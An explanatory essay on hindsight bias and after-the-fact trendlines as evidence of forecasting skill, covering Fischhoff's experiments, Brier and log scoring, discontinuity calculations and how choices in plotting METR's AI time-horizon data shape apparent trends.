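# Hindsight bias and fitted trendlines as evidence of skill in forecasting technological breakthroughs

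## What it means to predict a technological breakthrough

A technological breakthrough is an advance that lets people do something they could not do before, or could do only much worse. Governments, companies and investors want to know about such advances early, so they ask experts, or they fit a curve to past data and extend it. Both methods are hard to evaluate, partly because a breakthrough looks different once it has happened.

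When Wilbur and Orville Wright flew near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in December 1903, almost nobody outside a small circle of experimenters expected powered flight. Yet curves plotted today can make it look due. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* charts how much power engines delivered for their weight, and the Wrights' flight falls at about the time when engines caught up with the muscle of birds. The flight may look predictable on this chart partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to judge it more foreseeable than it was, or to misremember one's own forecast as closer to it. But the impression may also be partly sound, since engines really were improving and somebody could have plotted them in 1900.

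Arguments about such cases usually involve the claims that breakthroughs were foreseeable from trends and that experts fail to see them coming. Both can be true of the same event if the trend existed but the experts were not looking at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued over these claims in an online debate about how suddenly AI would change the world. Yudkowsky held that people can always find precursors afterwards, however abrupt the event. Christiano answered that anyone who wants credit for foreseeing surprises has to make a prediction in advance.

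### Forecasts, retrodictions and trendlines

A forecast is a statement about an outcome, preferably with a probability and a date, that someone records before the outcome is known. An example is "There is a 30% chance that an aeroplane carries a person for a mile before the end of 1910", because anyone can check on 1 January 1911 whether this happened. "Men will fly one day" hardly qualifies, because it gives no date by which to check it.

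A retrodiction is an account, made after an event, of how a theory or trend would have predicted it. The engine chart supports a retrodiction of the Wright Flyer. It still has some value, because Kokotajlo expected the pattern before his research assistant had collected the full data, and the data could have proved him wrong. But he already knew the date of the Wrights' flight when he chose to plot power-to-weight. A trendline is after-the-fact if someone who already knew of the event chose its measure, period or shape, even if every point on it is accurate.

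The two can be hard to tell apart. In the 2021 debate, Christiano discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He guessed that a plot of Go programs' playing strength against time or research spending would look unremarkable. He did not know the details, so he was predicting data he had not seen. But he also knew roughly how things had turned out, and he said he should not get much credit.

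Trend extrapolation means continuing a curve fitted to past data beyond the last data point. An engineer who extrapolated the power-to-weight ratio of engines in 1900 would have forecast only the ratio of future engines. To forecast flight, the engineer would also have had to assume that aeroplanes become possible at roughly the power-to-weight ratio of a bird, and the forecast depends heavily on that assumption. The assumption looks obvious on a chart that already includes the Wright Flyer.

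One way to test extrapolation on old data is a hindcast, in which an analyst applies a fixed forecasting rule to only the earlier data and scores the forecast against the later data. The rule might be to extend the last twenty years in a straight line for another ten. The analyst applies it to the data up to 1850, then to the data up to 1860, and so on. The rule has to stay the same throughout, because adjusting it until it gives 1903 would be fitting a trendline after the fact.

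Forecasters without a usable trendline often start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. The choice of class can determine the forecast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's blog summary of their debate, Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, which suggests a sudden arrival. Christiano compared it with chess engines, ships and world economic output, which suggests a gradual one.

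### Jumps and surprises

People often use "discontinuous" and "surprising" as if they meant the same thing. A discontinuity is a jump above the previous trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The definition comes with a calculation, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by a research group, sets out:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value)

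Suppose the last record stood at 600 units five years ago, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large.

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the earlier rate one chooses. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size is assumed to have been growing exponentially, with warships as a proxy for all ships. Fitting a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, reduces that to only 11 or 13 years.

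The formula also fails for the first thing of its kind. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an AI Impacts essay on artificial general intelligence, gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of these scooters went from zero to one, which is equivalent to infinitely many years of earlier progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside. The Wright Flyer has the same problem because there is no earlier airspeed trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' history of airspeed records starts in 1903, and its only jump of more than ten years' progress is a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, in 1956. Measuring the Flyer would require a broader measure, such as the speed of travel by any means, and its first short hops may not register on that measure at all.

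A surprise is an event that a forecaster had thought unlikely, so whether something is a surprise, unlike whether it is a discontinuity, depends on who is forecasting. AI Impacts calculates that the Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, was a jump of roughly 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure, but it can hardly have surprised Parisians who had watched it go up. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message, and it was also a large funded project that people could follow while it was under way. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. The scientists building them for the American government had reason to think the bomb might work, but newspaper readers did not, because the project was secret.

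An event can also continue a trend and still surprise people who had never looked at the trend, or who had expected it to stop. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict the next word of a text. In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3 mostly continued the existing trend on one standard measure of how well such programs predict. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that this continuation was itself the shock, because so many people had dismissed the idea that simply making the programs larger would keep working.

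### Four things a forecaster may get right

A forecaster can be right about whether a breakthrough will happen, when it will happen, what method will produce it, and what effect it will have. Forecasters are right about some of these and wrong about others more often than one might expect, and people easily mistake success on one for success on all.

Correctly predicting that a breakthrough will happen, without giving a date, is the weakest kind of success, because such a prediction can be confirmed but never refuted. It is still some evidence of skill when informed people call the breakthrough impossible.

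Extrapolation helps most with predicting when a breakthrough will arrive, provided the forecaster knows which point on the curve corresponds to the event. The date also depends on what counts as arrival. Yudkowsky imagines a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car years before regulators allowed anyone to buy it. Forecasts of the prototype and the product could then differ by years and both be right.

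A forecast can specify the method that will produce a breakthrough. A trendline of engine performance would have given an investor no reason to back the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers who concentrated on how a pilot could control an aircraft in flight and built a wind tunnel to test wings. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about the future of AI in 2008 and expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Astral Codex Ten notes that machine learning has since moved much faster than brain copying. Hanson's forecast of the method now looks poor, but his forecast that the change would be gradual needs a separate test.

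Predicting when a technology will be invented is different from predicting its effects. According to AI Impacts, aeroplanes produced a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic only in 1919, with the first non-stop flight. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the aeroplane's invention in 1903 could still have been wrong by sixteen years about when it would speed up ocean travel. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives but did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective, though the group calls its evidence on cost-effectiveness weak.

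### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts that state probabilities can be graded on calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match the frequency of the events. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten should occur. If twenty-five occur, the events the forecaster rated 20% likely happened 50% of the time.

Good calibration alone is cheap, because a forecaster can get it by repeating the base rate. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

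Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Anna gives a 70% chance that an aeroplane will fly by a certain date, and Ben gives 20%. If it flies, Anna scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Ben scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

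A forecaster's scores are averaged over many questions. Suppose there are a hundred questions, of which twenty turn out "yes". One forecaster says 20% every time, is perfectly calibrated, and averages 0.16. Another says 80% on twenty questions, of which sixteen come true, and 5% on the other eighty, of which four come true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but averages 0.07. The difference comes entirely from the second forecaster's ability to tell which questions were more likely to turn out "yes".

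The log score is the logarithm of the probability *q* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂ *q*

The logarithmic score is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. With base 2, the difference between two scores is in bits, and a forecaster who leads by one bit gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did. Anna scores log₂ 0.7 = −0.51 and Ben scores log₂ 0.2 = −2.32, so Anna leads by 1.8 bits. If the aeroplane had stayed on the ground, Anna would have scored log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 and Ben log₂ 0.8 = −0.32, so Ben would have led by 1.4 bits.

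Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, if the forecaster's true belief is *b* and the stated probability is *p*, the expected score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *b*.

The Brier and log scoring rules differ most on rare events, which breakthroughs often are. Suppose one expert gave a breakthrough a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998. Their log scores are −6.6 and −13.3, because the first expert gave the event a hundred times the probability. An expert who had said 0% would have a log score of minus infinity.

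### Why one event is a poor test

The aeroplane's flight is some evidence that Anna is a better guide than Ben. She gave it a probability of 70% and he gave it 20%, so an observer who began with no view about which of them was better should now favour Anna by 3.5 to 1. That is about as much evidence as seeing a coin land heads twice in a row gives that it has heads on both sides. Ben may still be well calibrated, because things called 20% likely are supposed to happen one time in five, and nobody can compute his calibration from a single answer.

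Stronger evidence requires many questions. Suppose Anna says 70% each time and is right 70% of the time, while a rival has no information and always says 50%. Anna gains an average of 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits, per question. She needs about 42 independent questions to build a lead of five bits, which corresponds to odds of 32 to 1. A single event can be strong evidence only against someone who thought it almost certain not to happen, like the expert who gave it 0.01%.

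Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking many smaller questions that resolve soon. People with unusually accurate results in these tournaments are selected as superforecasters. Breakthroughs on the scale of the aeroplane are too rare to test forecasters this way, and few people have made a numerical forecast of even one beforehand.

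## How knowing the outcome changes judgment

People who say after a breakthrough that it was bound to happen may be right, but the remark alone doesn't show whether hindsight produced it. To test for hindsight, psychologists give two groups the same evidence and tell only one of them the outcome. Any difference between the groups' answers then comes from knowing the outcome. Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the experiments that started this line of research in the 1970s.

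### One war, four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage contained facts that favoured each side. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome to each group, out of four possible ones, as true, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

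These are the average estimates of the English-speaking students, with twenty in each group:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each of the four groups rated the ending it had read as more probable than the students who read no ending did. Those who read that the war ended in a stalemate with a peace settlement still thought a British victory was more likely than that ending. The figures in the last column add up to 171%, although everyone read the same passage.

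Fischhoff repeated the comparison with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. This gave him 24 reported outcomes, and each seemed more probable to the students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Few students called an outcome certain, which is why Fischhoff named the tendency "creeping determinism".

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. In a Hebrew-speaking group that read no ending, students rated this fact's importance 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and students who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Someone looking back at a breakthrough may likewise pick out the facts that lead to it, and choose a measure to plot from among them.

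Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high, not significantly better than the earlier 10.8. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who had been told the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. So people also overestimate how likely an outcome seemed to others who did not know it, which can make experts who missed an event look more careless than they were.

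### Recalling one's own forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to test hindsight bias with real forecasts. Before the trips, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space programme. After the trips, they asked the same students, without warning, to fill in their original numbers again, reconstructing any they had forgotten, and to mark which events they believed had happened.

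For those events, 67% of the students generally remembered their forecasts as higher than they had been after two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. The difference between the two delays is on the edge of statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened, where only 57% generally remembered their forecasts as lower than they had been, hardly more than chance.

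According to lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, a student who had originally said 30% would typically recall about 65% if the event had happened and 26% if it had not. The 65% figure is uncertain because few of the events that students thought unlikely actually happened.

By the students' later account, 10% of the events they had originally called impossible happened, as did 16% of those they had originally rated 5% likely. But almost none of the events they remembered rating below 30% happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% might resolve to be ready for anything with a 50% chance, then be surprised again when another event they rated 30% likely happens.

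It is less clear whether hindsight makes people overconfident about later forecasts. In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) count overconfidence among the bias's main consequences. They cite a horse-racing experiment in which people nudged towards hindsight bias became more confident about similar bets. But Silverstein (2025), whose dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* set out to test the link, describes it as long-standing speculation without empirical evidence.

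### Surprising research results

The closest laboratory match to scientific news, as opposed to wars and state visits, is *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977). It examined a complaint familiar to researchers, that a result was so predictable that the study need not have been done. Participants read about an experiment with two possible outcomes. Some learned the result of the first trial and estimated how likely further trials were to repeat it. Others were asked to imagine that the first trial had produced that result, and then made the same estimate.

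Both groups had the same information, since one knew the result and the other assumed it. Those who knew it were still more confident that it would hold up. Hindsight can therefore affect judgments about the future as well as the past. A reader of research news may find a result obvious and trust it too much without having seen further evidence. However, these were single experiments, whereas a technological breakthrough usually has a longer history in which people can look for signs that it was coming.

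### What a trendline adds

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, given the circumstances. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it oneself. The Nixon study measured memory distortion, whereas the students who read about the Gurkhas had made no forecast to misremember. Roese and Vohs cite experiments that separate the components, but they call this evidence sparse.

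A fitted trendline probably adds to hindsight bias mostly by making the outcome seem inevitable. Roese and Vohs trace this sense of inevitability to sensemaking, in which people build a causal story around an outcome, and they report that a better story produces a stronger bias. A trendline gives people an unusually tidy story, in which one quantity rose steadily and the event came when it reached a certain level. People looking ahead can usually imagine many causes leading to many results, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that when they look back from one result, they tend to settle on one or a few causes and forget about chance.

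A fitted trendline may also make a breakthrough seem more foreseeable in hindsight. People often mistake the ease of understanding an explanation for a sign that the outcome was predictable, and a chart is easy to understand. The trendline has less to do with memory distortion, which is misremembering one's own earlier forecast, because a viewer may never have made one.

Animation can strengthen hindsight bias. Roese and his colleagues presented a road accident to people either as a computer animation or as text with a diagram, and the bias was more than twice as large with the animation. A printed trendline is static, like the diagram, so the experiment does not show that it would strengthen the bias as the animation did.

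Hindsight also makes people think an outcome became clear earlier than it did. In a 2009 experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched or read about a short sequence of events and repeatedly estimated how likely one ending was. Afterwards they tried to recreate those estimates. They remembered the pattern of their growing confidence well, but placed all of it too early. By the same process, someone who became convinced that a technology would work only in the last year before it did might remember having expected it for two years.

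### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses found a modest average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who does not, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

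Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the answer people gave, which they called small. This corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size, so the two analyses agree more closely than their figures appear to. They also estimated that the bias might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the conditions.

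Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. The averages may therefore overstate the effect for historical events, which resemble technological breakthroughs more closely than almanac questions do.

Recent attempts to repeat the original experiments have produced different results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely followed both classic designs. They found an effect size (*d*) of 0.60 among 890 people when they repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked students to ignore the outcome, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. They found an effect size of 0.40 among 608 people when they repeated the Slovic and Fischhoff experiment, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

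Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians. Their preprint, *Hindsight Bias*, reports no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, with a *d* of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but that study also concerned depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so it may be part of the same project.

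The Brazilian result counts against treating 10 points as the standard size of hindsight bias. It hardly overturns the other evidence, given the larger successful replication and the many studies in the meta-analyses. The effect may depend on the participants or on how the translated passages read, but neither explanation has much evidence yet.

### Experts and very surprising events

The evidence is mixed on whether experts show less hindsight bias. They might, because they make better forecasts and remember them more clearly. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller bias among people familiar with the task. Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between expertise and the bias. They used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise than Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, according to Roese and Vohs.

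In one of the better individual tests, baseball players using a batting simulator predicted where each ball would go, saw where it went, and then tried to recall their predictions. Expert players showed less hindsight bias than novices. But batters learn the result of every swing within seconds, and weather forecasters learn whether they were right within a day. Roese and Vohs suspect that expertise protects people from the bias only where feedback is this clear and frequent. Experts on technological breakthroughs wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and may see only a few results in a career. They also know enough to explain almost any outcome fluently, which might make them feel they could have predicted it.

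A very surprising outcome can strengthen hindsight bias or weaken it. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reporting an outcome had a larger effect, measured as the change in odds, when students had thought that outcome unlikely. Later research found that surprise strengthens the bias only if people can explain what happened. If they can't, they may remember being surprised, and the bias can shrink or even reverse, so that they underestimate how foreseeable the event was. People may also say "I could never have seen that coming" to protect themselves. Roese and Vohs suggest that people say this about failures they had some control over, such as setbacks at work, while spectators tend to claim that they knew.

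On the day a breakthrough is announced, people may remember well how astonished they were. A trendline that appears a week later provides the explanation they lacked, and so could produce hindsight bias in people who had not shown it before.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helped in Fischhoff's experiments. Asking them how things might have turned out otherwise has the best record of reducing hindsight bias. In a 1988 study, doctors read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each of the competing diagnoses might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs cite similar findings from finance, law and politics, and they cite Slovic and Fischhoff for a similar finding about scientific results.

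Listing reasons why a different outcome could have happened reduces hindsight bias only when the list is short. People who have to produce ten reasons find it hard, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was never plausible. Their hindsight bias then grows. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

They call the technique consistently effective, but this is hard to reconcile with Guilbault and colleagues, who found as much hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. One possible reason is that Guilbault and colleagues pooled every kind of remedy, so methods that fail could hide one that works. A cautious reader would expect the technique to help somewhat.

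Roese and Vohs suggest displaying a chart's data in several ways and removing part of the data to see whether the picture changes. Someone who finds the Wright Flyer obvious on a chart of engine power could plot a few other quantities that mattered to flight and see whether they also point to 1903. Writing a forecast down beforehand avoids much of the trouble, because people can then check their memory against it.

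### Learning from an outcome

Raising an estimate after the event can be reasonable, because people learn from outcomes. Fischhoff and Beyth made this point themselves with an urn that contains an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate for the next draw should rise, to 4/7 (about 57%) if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

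After the fifth draw, what we now believe about the urn makes 57% the right forecast for the sixth ball. The probability of the fifth ball, given what was known before it was drawn, is still 50%. Someone who says it was 57% likely given what was known then has learned correctly about the urn but shows hindsight bias about the fifth draw.

In historical cases, unlike urn examples, nobody knows exactly how strong the earlier evidence was. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Brian Hedden (2019) argues that a juror judging how probable a train derailment was on the evidence available beforehand may reasonably give a higher figure if she knows that it happened. She may have misread the evidence, and the derailment suggests that if she did, she underestimated the probability. Kevin Dorst, in the essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, applies similar reasoning to people who are unsure how confident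 they used to be. If their opinions tend to be accurate, an event's occurrence is evidence that they had thought it likely.

A worked example shows how this goes. Suppose a historian is trying to work out how likely a well-informed engineer in 1900 would have thought powered flight by 1905. She considers two answers, 20% and 60%, equally plausible, so her best estimate is 40%. She then learns that the Wrights flew in 1903. If the engineer's probabilities were sound, flight was three times as likely in the case where he would have said 60%. Her confidence in that case should therefore rise from 50% to 75%, and her new estimate is

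0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

She has raised it by ten points without any error in reasoning. Fischhoff's students shifted by about the same amount. They too had to judge how strongly a passage favoured each outcome, and they had no reason to suspect that most of the endings were false. Some of their shift may have been reasonable, as Fischhoff allowed. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, a reply to Hedden, points out that researchers in the field often recognise the principles behind his argument.

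The Nixon study is harder to defend in this way. Suppose the engineer gave 100 events a 20% chance and another 100 a 60% chance. If he was well calibrated, 20 of the first group and 60 of the second happen. His forecasts for those 80 events averaged 50%, which is what the historian would guess. Rational guesses about forgotten forecasts should therefore be right on average, even among events that happened. Most of the Israeli students, however, remembered numbers that were too high. Fischhoff and Beyth reported counts and medians, so the comparison with an average is rough, but the errors look larger and more one-sided than rational guessing would produce.

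The case for raising the estimate also depends on having no record of the engineer's original one. If the historian finds a letter in which he wrote "20%", she can learn nothing more about what he believed from the flight of 1903. A commenter on Dorst's essay objected that anyone who asks what a person expected at a given time must leave out everything learned since. That is right when a record exists, but without one the outcome is legitimate evidence, though it is weak and people seem to overuse it.

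Learning and bias may come from the same mental process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) follows up an earlier experiment in which people estimated the values of some objects and then learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Participants' estimates for new objects improved, but they also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been.

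The Wright Flyer's 1903 flight was good evidence that engines had become light and powerful enough, and anyone forecasting the next aeroplane was right to use it. A critic who says that engineers in 1900 should have expected the flight needs different evidence, showing that they already had reason to think an engine with a bird's power-to-weight ratio would be enough.

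## Why a line drawn after the event looks like a forecast

A critic may cite a trendline as a reason engineers in 1900 should have expected powered flight. Unlike the engineers, the critic already knows what outcome the line has to reach. Fitting a curve requires choosing the measure, the start date, the scale of the axis, the shape of the curve, which records count and whether to include the event itself. Knowing about the event can influence all six choices, even if every data point is accurate and the critic is honest.

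### Measure, scale and shape

Recent measurements of AI illustrate how these choices work, because the data are public and several people have plotted them differently. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates.

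In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and that of its successor GPT-5 at 214 minutes. OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on perplexity, though they are almost three years apart. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages. Someone explaining GPT-5.2 after its release could therefore plot steep growth by choosing time horizon, or almost none by choosing perplexity.

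A logarithmic axis can make a poor forecast look close. Every doubling takes up the same height on such an axis, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. If the axis runs from one to a million, which is about twenty doublings, an event at twice the trendline's value misses the line by a twentieth of the chart's height, and a viewer may not notice. If the quantity doubles every ten years, that gap is a ten-year error in the date. A logarithmic axis is still often the right choice for a technology that improves by percentages.

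The shape of the curve matters most when the analyst extends it. A steeper curve can account for most of a jump, as the hyperbolic curve did for the *Great Eastern*. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It also considered a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, but decided against it because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings.

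### Start date

METR's January 2026 table contains three doubling times for the same measure, depending on where the data begin. The last two columns below are calculated from those doubling times. The final column starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the longest in METR's table.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
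| 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6-fold | about 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold | about 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold | about 90 hours |

A model with a horizon of either 19 or 90 hours in late 2026 would be on trend, depending on the trendline's start date. An analyst who waited for the result could choose the start date that matched it.

The three figures need not conflict. If progress sped up around 2024, the latest start date is the best guide to the near future. But according to *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the new figures, only six data points supported a possible speed-up when METR first mentioned it in its original 2025 report. By August 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The case for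 a speed-up has become stronger since then. Someone forecasting in 2023 could not have known that 2024 would be a good start date for the trendline.

The choice of test tasks also affects the trend. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR re-tested only 14 of 33 models on the new set, and the 196-day figure uses old estimates for the models from before 2023.

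On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow. According to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions, the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The January doubling times are therefore probably a little too short. At 131 days per doubling, a 20% cut equals about 42 days of progress, which is small compared with the effect of the start date.

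A later reanalysis also found the trend fairly stable when the period stayed the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact although some are guesses. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. One reason is that multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trendline up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, although an error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

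METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The same news report changes the start date when it says that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was seven months, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives about four months only for the period since 2024.

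Claims of acceleration compare two periods, so they leave even more room for choice. Earlier in November, METR reported on a study inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index of test scores that the company uses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, comparing the past year with a more typical period would give a smaller speed-up.

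### Which records count

The Anthropic study also shows why it matters which models go on the chart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz considers it valid to read the data on publicly released models as showing one jump, Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that this reading fails once METR's chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which continue to rise faster than the old trend.

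Even with those models included, the data fit more than one possible history. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew the chart without trendlines, then with only public models, then with only Opus models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well. Moving the change of slope ten weeks later raised that ratio to 1.69. Both METR's chart and dprkay's version show progress speeding up, but only dprkay's includes a sudden jump.

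A gap in the records can come from limited staff time as easily as from selective reporting. After its May 2026 update, METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and METR warned readers not to treat its list as complete. Leaving out test tasks can also greatly change a single model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. METR suspects that the model is simply good at a few of the public tasks.

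### Putting the event in the fit

A fitted line bends towards every point it includes, and it bends most towards points at the ends. Statisticians measure this with leverage, which is how far the line moves at a point when that point's value rises by one unit. For a straight line fitted by least squares to *n* equally spaced points, the leverage of the last point is

leverage = (4*n* − 2) ÷ (*n*(*n* + 1))

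With five points this is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6. The line moves 60% of the way towards the last point, leaving a visible gap 40% as large as the gap from a line fitted to the first four points.

Suppose a machine's performance in four successive years is 10, 20, 30 and 40, and then a breakthrough takes it to 100. A line through the first four years gives 50 for the fifth, so the breakthrough is 50 above it. A line fitted to all five years gives 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, which puts the breakthrough only 20 above the line and the fourth year 20 below it. A viewer who sees only the finished chart might take both gaps for ordinary scatter. The slope has also doubled from 10 a year to 20, so progress looks as if it was always fast.

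The effect is larger for short series. With twenty points, 81% of the original gap remains visible. With three points, only 17% remains, and with two points the gap disappears, because a straight line passes through any two points. If the six models behind METR's first hint of a speed-up had been evenly spaced, the newest would have had a leverage of 0.52, so including it in the fit would have removed about half of any gap between it and the earlier trend.

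Fitting the line only to data from before the event and then extending it removes this problem, but the analyst still knows the outcome when making the other five choices.

### Sixty chances to be right

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, described a similar problem in psychology. Most people recognise that it is misleading to run many analyses and report only the best. Gelman and Loken were more concerned with researchers who run only one analysis but would have chosen another if the data had been different. Such researchers can honestly say they never went looking for a good result.

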